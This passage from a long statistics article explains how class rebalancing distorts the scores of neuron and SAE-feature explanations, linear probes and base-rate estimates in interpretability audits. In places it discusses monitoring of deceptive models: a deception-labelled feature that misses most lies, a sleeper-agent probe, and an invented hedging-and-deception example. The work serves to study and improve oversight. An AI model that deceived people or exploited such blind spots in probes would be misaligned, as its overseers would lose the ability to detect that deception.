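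Oikarinen and colleagues asked which statistics can distinguish a correct explanation from one that is too narrow or too broad. They compared 18 metrics, including two versions of correlation with top-and-random sampling, using two tests. The *missing-labels test* deletes half of the concept labels at random to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The *extra-labels test* adds labels to random inputs until the number of labels doubles, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. In both tests, the score should fall by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

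The tests covered real units in eight settings. Six used image models, with datasets of objects, places and birds, and two used the output neurons of GPT-2 models. The tests also covered simulated ideal units that fire exactly when the concept is present, at frequencies from about 1 in 2 down to 1 in 10,000. A metric passes only if its score falls for more than 90% of units in both tests, on both real and simulated units.

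Like Huang and his co-authors, the paper treats activation as the truth, so the table translates its terms. The figures are for real units.

| Statistic, as named here | Name in the paper | Score fell: labels deleted | Score fell: labels added | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| True positive rate | Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
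| AUROC | Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Mean accuracy on firing and silent inputs | Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| Pearson correlation, uniform sampling | Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random | Correlation (T&R) | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

Intersection over union, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve (again with activation as the truth) also pass. However, cosine similarity became almost useless for picking the right explanation when the researchers added 1 to every activation, which changes nothing of substance.

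The 60.3% for top-and-random sampling is an average of very different results. In the two bird settings, where every concept appears in at least 5% of pictures, the score fell for 93% and 94% of units. In the other six settings, it fell for 45% to 51% of units, about the rate expected by chance.

The sample contained 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. For an ideal unit, all the extra labels fall on inputs where the unit is inactive, so the score can drop only if at least one of the 25 random inputs has an extra label. If the concept's true frequency is γ, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − γ)²⁵. This chance falls sharply as the concept gets rarer, from 93% for a concept in a tenth of inputs to 22% for one in a hundred and 2.5% for one in a thousand. The paper's simulations gave 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7%.

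Another experiment used units whose function is known, such as the output neuron for a given ImageNet class. The researchers scored every pairing of unit and explanation, then used average precision (where 1 is perfect) to measure how well each metric ranked correct pairings above incorrect ones. Over ten settings, the correlation metric averaged 0.877 with uniform sampling and 0.661 with top-and-random sampling. The precision metric alone averaged 0.672, so adding random inputs and computing a correlation did no better than checking only the strongest activations.

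The distortion from top-and-random sampling depends on which wrong labels are among the candidates. When the candidates were 1,000 ImageNet classes with their true labels, both uniform and top-and-random sampling scored above 0.999. Adding 400 broader categories lowered the score to 0.940 for uniform sampling and 0.437 for top-and-random. Labels for SAE features resemble this harder case, because a model that writes a label can always choose a broader phrase. Output neurons may differ from hidden units, as the paper acknowledges, so the exact figures may not carry over.

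A feature labeled "deception" can therefore have a high score even if it is inactive during most deception. This would explain the features in *The Secret Agenda* that had such labels but did not activate during most of the lies, although that study did not examine how the labels had been scored.

### Why AUROC fails

AUROC is the same at any base rate, which makes it attractive for case-control data, but the cause of this invariance also makes it fail the missing-labels test. The paper's "AUC" treats activation as the ground truth and fails the extra-labels test instead.

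If half of the labels are deleted for a concept that occurs in 1 passage in 1,000, the passages that lose their labels move into the concept-absent class, where they make up about 1 in 2,000. An ideal unit for the concept still activates on them, so its false positive rate rises from zero to 0.05% and its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.99975. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and phi from 1 to 0.71, because half of the unit's activations now count as false positives.

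AUROC does not depend on the relative size of the two classes, so it holds steady under rebalancing. For the same reason, a labelling error that affects half of the positives barely changes it if those positives are few compared with the negatives. F1 and phi depend on the number of false alarms relative to the number of positives, so they are sensitive to both the error and the base rate.

A statistic that does not depend on the base rate can still be sensitive to missing labels. The odds ratio depends on proportional changes in the false positive rate, so a small absolute increase can change it a lot when that rate is tiny. For unit B in the earlier comparison, which fires on 60% of passages with the concept and 0.1% of those without, deleting half the labels lowers the odds ratio from about 1,500 to 1,150. For unit A, which has a false positive rate of 5%, it falls only from 171 to about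 170.

An auditor choosing between two explanations of a unit should use F1 or correlation on data where the concept appears at its natural frequency, and reserve AUROC for comparisons across datasets.

### Newer ways of choosing the examples

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two scoring systems as dominant: the simulation method of Bills and his co-authors, and EleutherAI's Delphi, which is about 150 times cheaper. EleutherAI's *detection* score uses five activating examples from each tenth of the activation distribution and 20 random non-activating ones. A language model uses the explanation to predict which examples activate the feature. *DECODE* (2026) similarly takes five examples from each quarter of the distribution.

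Sampling both weak and strong activations fixes the threshold problem, but random negatives still rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad. If the concept occurs in 1% of passages where the feature is inactive, a random sample of 20 such passages has only an 18% chance of containing it. EleutherAI acknowledges this weakness and gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" would be wrong but still score well. EleutherAI's summary statistic, balanced accuracy, also fails the extra-labels test.

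Some recent studies use harder negatives. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 examples per feature in which the feature is inactive but a similar one activates. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) scores each description on 20 positives, 10 negatives with zero activation and 10 near misses. If an explanation is so broad that it fits all ten near misses, its balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.75, whereas with 20 random negatives it would probably stay at 1. However, the researcher decides how many near misses to include, so the score does not estimate how often the explanation fails in ordinary text.

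*SAEExplainer* (2026) instead selects test texts by concept. A language model writes five texts that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the explanation counts as faithful if mean activation is higher on the first five. This test can expose an explanation that is too broad, but not one that is too narrow. The narrow explanation "Stop after don't" would pass, because every text written to fit it would activate the feature.

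The choice of examples can affect explanation scores more than what is being compared. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that pipeline choices account for most of the variance in these scores, and that the corpus determines which features can get a score. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), simulation scores were higher on stored snippets than on natural stretches of text for 44 of 49 features, though the two sets also differed in length and composition. The paper concludes that the level of a score on such data reveals little about the explanation, but it does not show that published rankings of features are wrong.

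### Undoing the selection

An auditor who knows the sampling rates can correct for them by weighting each passage by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the legal-language example, each activating passage gets a weight of 5 and each non-activating passage gets a weight of 495.

| | Legal | Not legal |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 180 × 5 = 900 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Unit silent | 4 × 495 = 1,980 | 196 × 495 = 97,020 |

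The weighted table matches the corpus, so the true positive rate returns to 31% and phi to 0.52. Oikarinen and colleagues note that this kind of correction lets researchers oversample strong activations without failing the extra-labels test.

This example is unrealistically neat, because the sample contains exactly the expected number of silent legal passages. The estimate depends on those four passages. A 95% confidence interval for 4 in 200 runs from about 0.5% to 5%, which corresponds to a true positive rate between 15% and 62%. Labelling errors can distort the estimate even more. If labellers got 13% of passages wrong, about 25 silent passages would wrongly count as legal, each with a weight of 495, and the estimated true positive rate would drop to about 5%.

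Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured the 13% error rate among paid online workers labelling images, in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Their method selects images for which both the neuron's activation and a low-compute model's prediction of the concept are informative, then weights the results. It needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. A small constant in the formula gives every image some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for images that could never be sampled. To limit labelling errors, they combined the workers' answers with a prior probability that the concept was present.

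They then compared five explanation methods on 200 neurons from two vision models. The best method had an average correlation of 0.19, and the others averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. The best method, which two of the researchers had developed earlier, was the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations. The researchers suspect the other methods did worse partly because they focus on the strongest activations, which makes their explanations too specific.

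## What a probe trained on balanced classes learns

Rebalancing changes the statistics that describe a fixed unit. It can also change a probe itself, because the auditor trains the probe on the selected data. Training on equal numbers of concept-present and concept-absent passages can change the direction along which the probe reads the activations, the probability it outputs, or both. For logistic regression, a very common type of probe, statisticians worked out in the 1970s when rebalancing changes only the probability, and by how much. Their result depends on a condition that real probes probably meet only roughly.

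### The shift in the log-odds

A logistic probe models the log-odds of the concept as a weighted sum of the activations, f(x) = α + β·x. The slopes β give the direction, and the intercept α moves every score up or down together. Suppose the auditor keeps each concept-present passage with probability a(1) and each concept-absent passage with probability a(0), whatever its activations. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local Case-Control Sampling*, derive what happens to the log-odds from Bayes' rule:

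1. Among selected passages with activations x, the probability that the concept is present is P(C = 1 | x) · a(1) / P(S = 1 | x).
2. The probability that it is absent is P(C = 0 | x) · a(0) / P(S = 1 | x).
3. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(S = 1 | x), so the odds in the audit set are the odds in deployment multiplied by a(1)/a(0).
4. Taking logarithms gives g(x) = f(x) + b, where g(x) is the log-odds in the audit set and b = log[a(1)/a(0)].

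If f(x) = α + β·x is the true log-odds in deployment, then g(x) = (α + b) + β·x in the audit set, so only the intercept changes. Fithian and Hastie credit this result to Anderson (1972) and to Prentice and Pyke (1979). Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, cites a proof by Kagan that only the logistic link function has this property, so a probit probe, for example, would not keep its slopes.

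An auditor can turn a base rate of 1 in 1,000 into an even split by keeping every passage that contains the concept and one in 999 of the others. Then b = log 999, or about 6.91. A passage that the probe scores at 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of 2.94. Subtracting 6.91 gives −3.96, which is a probability of about 0.019. The running example's precision fell from 0.947 to 0.018 by the same arithmetic. A passage has an even chance of containing the concept in deployment when the balanced probe scores it at 0.999.

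Every passage's log-odds falls by the same amount, so the passages' order and the AUROC do not change. An auditor who only wants to rank passages for human review can ignore the shift. Reading the score as a probability requires correcting for it, using either the two selection rates or the base rate in deployment, which may need to be estimated.

The correction also assumes that the probe's scores are accurate probabilities on balanced data. An overfitted probe might score a passage at 0.9999 when 0.95 would be right, and the corrected score would then be 0.91 instead of 0.019.

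### How a coefficient can change sign

Rebalancing the classes leaves the slopes unchanged only if the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs. Otherwise, logistic regression finds the best approximation, which depends on the class mix. Fithian and Hastie use a fictitious disease to show how severe this problem can be. Half the population eats oatmeal, and 10% have a family history of the disease, independently of diet. Oatmeal protects people without a family history and harms people with one.

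| | Share of population | Log-odds | Probability | Log-odds, balanced | Probability, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history, no oatmeal | 45% | −5 | 0.7% | −1.0 | 28% |
| No history, oatmeal | 45% | −10 | 0.005% | −6.0 | 0.3% |
| History, no oatmeal | 5% | −4 | 1.8% | 0.0 | 51% |
| History, oatmeal | 5% | −1 | 27% | 3.0 | 95% |

(The paper prints 0.37 where the table has 27%, and a shift of 3.8 instead of 4.0. The logistic function of −1 is 0.27, and the coefficients below agree with that value.)

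The researcher in the example fits a model with one coefficient for oatmeal and one for family history. The model is wrong because the true effect of oatmeal on the log-odds is −5 for one group and +3 for the other. In a large random sample, the fitted oatmeal coefficient is 1.4 (an odds ratio of about 4), so oatmeal looks harmful. In a large sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, it is −0.83 (about 0.44), so oatmeal looks protective. More data would not help because the two estimates converge to these values as the samples grow.

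Both values are compromises between −5 and +3, the first about four-fifths of the way to +3 and the second about halfway. Logistic regression fits probabilities, so an error in the log-odds matters only as far as it changes a probability. In the general population, people without a family history almost never get the disease. Oatmeal lowers their risk by less than one percentage point, so a model that gets this effect completely wrong still fits almost as well. In the balanced sample, the same five-point drop in log-odds takes the probability from 28% to 0.3%. This change is about 40 times as large, so getting it wrong makes the fit much worse. People without a family history therefore lower the coefficient much more in the balanced sample, even though they make up only 54% of it, compared with 90% of the population.

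Under misspecification, the coefficients depend on the class mix, so an even split has no special status here. With the figures in the table, the coefficient for oatmeal crosses zero at about 2.2 healthy people per sick person, so oatmeal would appear slightly protective in a study with two controls per case and harmful in one with three.

The same thing could happen in an audit. In this invented example, deception replaces the disease, an SAE feature that fires on hedged language replaces oatmeal, and a feature that fires when the prompt gives the model something to hide replaces family history. In ordinary conversations, hedging might go with honest uncertainty and indicate that deception is less likely. When the model has something to hide, it might hedge to avoid the question. An auditor who trained a probe on these two features with balanced classes would report that hedging is a sign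 of honesty, but would report that it is a sign of deception if the classes were kept at their natural base rate. Neither report would be true of both kinds of conversation, but the second would be the better guide to which deployed replies are deceptive.

One remedy is to add the missing term to the model, here the product of the two features. This is feasible with two inputs, but 1,000 inputs have 500,500 squares and products, as Fithian and Hastie point out, and an activation vector of 2,304 numbers has about 2.7 million.

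The other remedy is to weight each passage by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in the legal-language example. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the equation that a weighted logistic fit solves, Σ wᵢxᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0, where yᵢ is the label of passage i, pᵢ its fitted probability and wᵢ its weight. With a weight of 1 for concept-present passages and 999 for the rest, the fit approaches the deployment coefficients as the sample grows. Weighting makes the estimate noisier, so Fithian and Hastie propose a more efficient design in which the chance of selection also depends on x.

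It is an open question how wrong a linear probe is likely to be on real activations. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) models text as the product of hidden discrete concepts and proves that, under certain conditions, a language model's representation of a text is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of those concepts given the text. If so, a linear logistic probe could be close to correctly specified. But the theorem concerns the representation that feeds the model's final layer, whereas auditors often probe middle layers. It also requires that the text leave almost no doubt about which concepts produced it, and deception that is invisible in the text falls far short of that condition.

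### Directions that depend on the class mix

Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe used the difference between the two class means, μ₁ − μ₀, instead of logistic regression to find a direction. Each mean is computed from one class alone, so changing the number of examples in either class affects how noisy the estimate is but not the quantity being estimated. This holds for distributions of any shape, provided the auditor samples at random within each class.

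A linear discriminant also accounts for how activations vary within each class. Its direction is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to noisy directions. Ding shows that if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the true log-odds are linear with exactly these slopes, and the base rate affects only the intercept. If the covariances differ, the log-odds also have squared and product terms, and the pooled matrix is πΣ₁ + (1 − π)Σ₀, where π is the share of positives in the training data, so the direction changes with π.

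In another of Fithian and Hastie's examples, balancing the classes greatly changed both the boundary and the precision-recall curve of the logistic models they fitted. Concept-absent cases centre on (0, 0) with a variance of 1 on both axes. Concept-present cases, 1% of the population, centre on (1.5, 1.5) with a variance of 0.3 on the first axis and 5 on the second. The results below are for the discriminant, which is easier to work out by hand.

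| Direction | Angle from first axis | AUROC | Share caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, any class mix | 45° | 0.867 | 28% |
| Discriminant, half and half | 12° | 0.927 | 3% |
| Discriminant, 1% positive | 44° | 0.870 | 27% |

Training on balanced classes turns the discriminant by 31 degrees. The new direction has a clearly better AUROC, but at a strict threshold it catches about an eighth as many concept-present cases. This happens because those cases vary so much along the second axis. With balanced classes, this variation counts as noise to avoid, but it also produces the extreme values that a strict threshold can catch and that concept-absent cases hardly ever reach. An auditor who chose by AUROC would pick the discriminant that is far worse at detecting rare events. The example has only two dimensions and a large difference in spread, but sparse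 features often have such a difference, so the same thing could easily happen with them.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. It does not use the labels, but the class mix still affects its results. As in the earlier correlation formula, a gap of δ between the class means adds π(1 − π)δ² to the variance, which is 0.25δ² at an even split and 0.001δ² at 1 in 1,000. If a concept has a gap of 3 and a within-class variance of 1, its direction has a variance of 3.25 in the balanced set and 1.01 in deployment data. An unrelated direction with a variance of 2, such as text length, would therefore rank below the concept in the balanced set and above it in deployment data. When an auditor reports that a concept is the main axis of variation in a model's activations, the result may be due to the dataset's class mix.

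### More dimensions than examples

The result about slopes assumes a large sample, and auditors often have fewer examples than the activation vector has entries. A flat boundary can then almost always separate the two classes perfectly. Plain logistic regression has no finite best fit in this situation, because larger slopes always improve it. Auditors therefore add a penalty. In the version that Ding describes, the fit minimises

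−(1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(β) + λ Σ {αβⱼ² + (1 − α)|βⱼ|}

where ℓᵢ is the log-likelihood of example i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The α here is a mixing constant, not the intercept. Setting it to 1 gives ridge regression, which shrinks all the slopes, and setting it to 0 gives the lasso, which sets many of them to zero.

The class mix affects the slopes of a penalised probe even when the logistic model is correct. For ridge regression with small slopes, a standard approximation gives

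β ≈ [V + (2λ / π(1 − π)) I]⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where V is the covariance matrix of all the training activations and I is the identity matrix. The class mix divides the penalty, so the same λ acts 250 times as strongly at 1 in 1,000 as at an even split. When the penalty term is much larger than V, the bracket is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, and the direction is nearly the difference of means. A logistic probe trained on very few positives may thus behave much like a difference-of-means probe, while the same code run on balanced data yields something closer to a discriminant.

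Auditors usually choose λ by cross-validation, which can offset some of this effect. But cross-validation on a balanced set selects the λ that works best on balanced data, and if the criterion is AUROC, it may lead to the wrong direction for a strict threshold, as in the table above.

### Five thousand examples of each class

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) is a recent case to check the theory against. The researchers trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and traced which of the models' sparse features raise each probe's score. They used 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples for each concept, which they state prevents class imbalance from biasing the probe's direction or its estimated accuracy.

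The claim about direction is true of the probe they used for tracing. That probe is a difference of means, so it would be equally free of such bias with 500 positives and 9,500 negatives. The even split makes the estimate more precise. If both classes have the same spread, the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With the same total number of labels, a split of 100 to 9,900 would therefore have about 25 times the variance of a split of 5,000 to 5,000.

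The paper measures accuracy with a different direction, which the researchers find by reducing the activations to their top 200 principal components and computing a linear discriminant there. The principal components depend on the class mix, but the discriminant does so only if the classes have different covariances. By the researchers' own account, the training set has 8,000 examples, after they hold back a fifth of the 10,000 for validation. Yet they justify the reduction by saying that the activations' 2,304 dimensions substantially exceed the number of training examples.

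Accuracy on an even split is a fair way to compare layers or concepts, but it doesn't predict a probe's precision in deployment. The toxicity probe for Gemma-2-2B has a validation accuracy of 90.0%. If its false positive and false negative rates are equal, its precision would be 0.9% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The threshold is also set as if the two classes were equally common, halfway between their mean scores.

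Little of this affects the paper's main findings. When the researchers removed features that mattered only to the toxicity probe, the probe's average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3 while the model's next token stayed the same. That experiment uses the difference-of-means direction, which doesn't depend on the class mix. The paper's other main result is that the structure of the traced circuits predicts how accurate a probe will be on balanced data.

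### Probes trained at 5% positive

Experiments more often fix the class mix at half and half than vary it on purpose. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) varied it in a large experiment for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, on subjects ranging from grammar to whether a headline made the front page, and trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They used 19 class mixes, from 5% to 95% positive, and gave each test set the same mix as its training set.

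They tested whether SAE features make better inputs for a probe than raw activations. They reasoned that if features correspond to concepts, a probe built on a few of them might need less data and cope better with imbalance. To build an SAE probe, they took the 16 or 128 features whose mean activation differed most between the classes, then fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to raw activations, including ridge-penalised logistic regression and logistic regression on principal components.

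For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They did this once with only the baselines to choose from and once with SAE probes added. This is a stricter comparison than counting how often an SAE probe wins, because SAE probes get credit only when an auditor could have known in advance to use them. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any of the 19 mixes, although the procedure selected them for up to 40 datasets under some conditions.

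This is good evidence that SAE features are not a general fix for class imbalance, at least within that range. But many audits involve much lower base rates. A 5% share is 50 times the running example's base rate of 1 in 1,000. Going from an even split to 5% shifts the log-odds by 2.9, less than half the 6.9 needed to reach 1 in 1,000. Testing lower shares would also have been difficult with the available data. The smallest test sets have about 100 examples, so they would contain about five positives at 5%, and most would contain none at 1 in 1,000.

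The experiment also could not detect the two effects described above. AUROC does not depend on the intercept, so a probe whose probabilities were wrong by a factor of 50 would score just as well. The training and test sets always had the same class balance, so no probe trained on balanced data was tested on imbalanced data.

An auditor can easily check for the second effect by training the same probe at two class mixes, such as 50% and 5%, and comparing the directions. If the logistic model is correct and the penalty is negligible, the directions should agree apart from sampling noise, and the intercepts should differ by 2.9. If the directions differ by more than that noise, the balanced probe's weights partly reflect the auditor's choice of mix, and subtracting a constant from its scores will not correct for that.

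## Estimating how common a concept is in deployment and resetting thresholds

Subtracting a constant from a balanced probe's log-odds converts its score into a deployment probability, but the constant depends on the concept's base rate in deployment, which can't be estimated from a balanced audit set. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes the same problem in medicine, where a classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people is used on patients whose rate of disease is unknown.

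Auditors usually have plenty of unlabelled deployment traffic, and three standard methods estimate the base rate from a unit's or probe's outputs on that traffic. All three assume *prior shift*, meaning that the base rate differs between the audit set and deployment but the distribution of activations within each class does not.

### Three estimators

The simplest method comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on disease screening. A unit with true positive rate t and false positive rate f fires on a share q = πt + (1 − π)f of deployment passages. Solving for the base rate gives

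π = (q − f) / (t − f)

In the running example, the unit fires on 5.085% of deployment passages, so π = (0.05085 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.001. The auditor measures q on unlabelled traffic and takes t and f from the audit set, so the estimate is valid only if both rates are the same in deployment. The formula also requires t to be larger than f.

Confusion-matrix inversion extends this to any number of classes, which helps when an audit uses more than two, such as harassment, violence and neither. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) call their version black-box shift estimation in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*.

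1. On labelled audit data that the classifier did not train on, tabulate the share of cases with each combination of predicted and true class. This is the matrix C.
2. Run the classifier on deployment data and record the share of each prediction, μ.
3. Solve Cw = μ. Each entry of w is a class's share in deployment divided by its share in the audit set.
4. Multiply each entry by the class's share in the audit set.

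For the running example, step 3 is a pair of equations:

0.450w₁ + 0.025w₀ = 0.05085

0.050w₁ + 0.475w₀ = 0.94915

The solution is w₁ = 0.002 and w₀ = 1.998, and halving both gives shares of 0.001 and 0.999. With two classes, this method always gives the same answer as Rogan and Gladen's. It requires an invertible matrix and audit examples of every deployment class, but the classifier's scores need not be accurate probabilities. The estimated weights for rare classes can be negative, and Lipton and his co-authors set these to zero before retraining a classifier.

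The third method, from Saerens and co-authors, uses the whole score instead of a yes-or-no decision. It applies expectation-maximisation (EM), a technique for fitting models when some of the data, here the labels, are missing.

1. Start with a guess for π, usually the audit set's base rate.
2. Correct the probe's probability for every deployment passage to that guess. For a probe trained on balanced classes, a score p becomes πp / [πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)].
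3. Average the corrected probabilities over all passages. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Five rounds were enough in the experiments by Saerens and colleagues, but a rare concept can take far longer. The unit in the running example has only two possible scores, and its estimate goes from 50% to 13.9%, 5.4%, 3.1%, 2.2% and 1.7%. After five rounds, the estimate is still 17 times the true value, and it needs well over a hundred more rounds to come within 10% of it.

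EM needs accurate probabilities, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states. Probes are often overconfident, so the usual remedy is to recalibrate them before running EM. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends a recalibration method that corrects both overconfidence and systematic bias towards particular classes. A language model that gives probabilities without training on the task has no training base rate. According to *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), the base-rate correction then has to start from the prior implicit in the model's answers.

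*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) proves that EM recovers the true base rate under one departure from prior shift, in which the two classes' densities change but the ratio between them stays the same.

None of the three methods did especially well in the original tests. Saerens and his co-authors trained a small neural network on 500 artificial cases of each class and applied it to data with 10% positives. EM gave an average estimate of 14.7%, and the confusion matrix gave 18.1%. Some of the matrix's excess probably arose because they had computed it on the training data, where a network usually looks more accurate than it is. An error of five percentage points is tolerable at a base rate of 10%, but at 0.1% it would make the estimate about fifty times too high.

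### A false positive rate of 5.2% instead of 5.0%

Suppose the unit's false positive rate in deployment is 0.052, while the auditor believes it is 0.050. The true base rate is still 0.0010. The unit fires on 0.0010 × 0.90 + 0.9990 × 0.052 = 0.05285 of passages, and the auditor calculates

π = (0.05285 − 0.050) / 0.85 ≈ 0.0034

An error of 0.2 percentage points has more than tripled the estimate. If the true rate were 0.048 instead, the estimate would be −0.0014, which is impossible.

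The cause is the subtraction in the numerator. At this base rate q and f are nearly equal, and the whole signal is the difference of 0.00085 between them. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, who measure rule-breaking content on Pinterest, give an approximate variance for the estimate:

Var(π̂) ≈ [Var(q̂) + π̂²Var(t̂) + (1 − π̂)²Var(f̂)] / (t̂ − f̂)²

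For a rare concept, π̂² is tiny, so uncertainty about the true positive rate adds little to the variance of the estimate, while uncertainty about the false positive rate counts almost in full. With 500 audit passages in each class and 100,000 unlabelled deployment passages, the 95% interval around an estimated prevalence of 0.1% runs from zero to about 2.4%. Nearly all of the variance comes from the 500 concept-absent passages, so adding more deployment passages would barely narrow the interval.

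To estimate the base rate to within half of its value, the auditor would need about a million labelled concept-absent passages. Labelling around 15,000 random deployment passages and counting the positives would achieve the same precision. Unlabelled deployment traffic can't replace the labelled concept-absent passages, even though 99.9% of it is concept-absent, because the estimate of f would then equal q and the formula would return zero.

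Even with a very good test, uncertainty about the false positive rate can make a prevalence estimate imprecise. *When Bayes goes bad* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) examines a survey in Melbourne in late 2020, in which 77 of 4,799 blood samples (1.6%) tested positive for COVID-19 antibodies. The test had detected 97 of 102 known positives and given false positives on 3 of 800 samples from before the pandemic. Correcting for these error rates with Rogan and Gladen's formula gives an estimated prevalence of 1.3%. But three errors in 800 are compatible with a false positive rate from about 0.08% to 1.1%, and across that range the estimate falls from 1.6% to 0.5%.

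A Bayesian model can include such uncertainty in its estimate by treating both error rates as unknown, with priors based on the calibration counts. However, as Kuh and colleagues added demographic variables to their model, its estimate drifted towards zero. This happened even when they used the model to predict the sample it had learned from, so the drift was not a correction for an unrepresentative sample. They traced it to weak priors on the regression coefficients, which affected the estimated specificity (one minus the false positive rate). An auditor who uses a model like this should check that it reproduces the share of passages on which the unit actually fired.

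A report of a corrected base rate should include its interval, the number of concept-absent passages used to estimate f, and the source of those passages. If the interval includes zero, the data support only an upper limit on the base rate.

### The same correction for AI judges

Several recent papers apply Rogan and Gladen's formula to AI judges, which are language models that label or grade text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. When the judge flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the formula gives a negative estimate, which the researchers record as zero. A zero recorded this way means the base rate is too low for this judge to measure. The researchers correctly resample the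 judge's error rates along with the papers to compute confidence intervals, but the method still assumes that those rates are constant across all 65,704 pairs.

A judge that misses most cases can make a concept look rarer than it is. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, the judge caught about a fifth of the defects. If such a judge flags one case in ten, the correction formula gives a true rate between 29% and 56%. The paper presents this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it measured the judge's recall by type of defect rather than by conversational turn. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, so no formula could recover the base rate.

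*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing calibration labels between the classes to make the interval as short as possible. For the running example, the variance formula implies about one concept-present passage for every 700 concept-absent ones. Lipton and his co-authors recommend an even split for an investigator who has no idea what the deployment shares will be, but an auditor generally knows at least that deception or misuse is rare.

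Another estimator, PPI++, starts from a labelled random sample of deployment and uses the judge only to reduce noise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) writes it as

π̂ = Ȳ + λ(q̂ − q̂_cal)

where Ȳ is the share of positives in the labelled sample, q̂_cal is the share of that sample the judge flags, q̂ is the share it flags in the unlabelled data, and λ is a constant chosen to reduce variance. It doesn't need t and f to carry over from anywhere. But even with unlimited unlabelled data, the variance can fall only by a fraction φ², the square of the phi correlation in deployment. For the running example's unit, φ is 0.12, so the saving is 1.5%.

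### Labelling the alarms

The most efficient approach for a rare concept is usually to label a random sample of the passages on which the unit fires in deployment. This gives the unit's precision in deployment, and

π = q × precision / t

With 1,000 labelled alarms, the auditor in the running example would find about 18 real ones. That is enough to estimate the base rate to within about 46% in either direction, slightly better than Rogan and Gladen's formula would do with a million concept-absent passages. This calculation doesn't use the false positive rate. It still uses the true positive rate, but an error in that rate changes the estimate only in proportion. If the unit catches 45% of cases instead of the assumed 90%, the estimate is half the true value.

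Labelling alarms also reduces the effect of the labeller's mistakes. Dobi and colleagues note that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content produces about as many false detections as true ones. Among the alarms in the running example, the concept is almost 18 times as common, so the same labeller would inflate the count by only about 6%. The labeller's error rate may well be higher on alarms, though, since they include the most confusing harmless passages.

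Pinterest's system is a more general version of this. Each day it samples posts with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from an existing model. A language model labels the sample, and the estimate weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection. Low-scoring posts also have some chance of selection, so the method needs no assumption about what share of violations the risk score would catch. Over a year of daily use, sampling by risk raised the share of positives in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Relying too heavily on the risk score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the result.

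### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

Once the base rate is known, an auditor can set the threshold from what each kind of error costs. If a miss costs K times as much as a false alarm, and p is the corrected probability that a passage contains the concept, the expected cost of staying silent is pK and the expected cost of flagging is 1 − p. Flagging is therefore worthwhile when

p > 1 / (1 + K)

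With K = 100, an auditor flags every passage with a probability above about 1%. At a base rate of 0.0010, this corresponds to a threshold of 0.91 on the scores of a probe trained on balanced classes. An auditor using the mistaken estimate of 0.0034 would set the threshold at 0.75 and raise more false alarms than K = 100 justifies.

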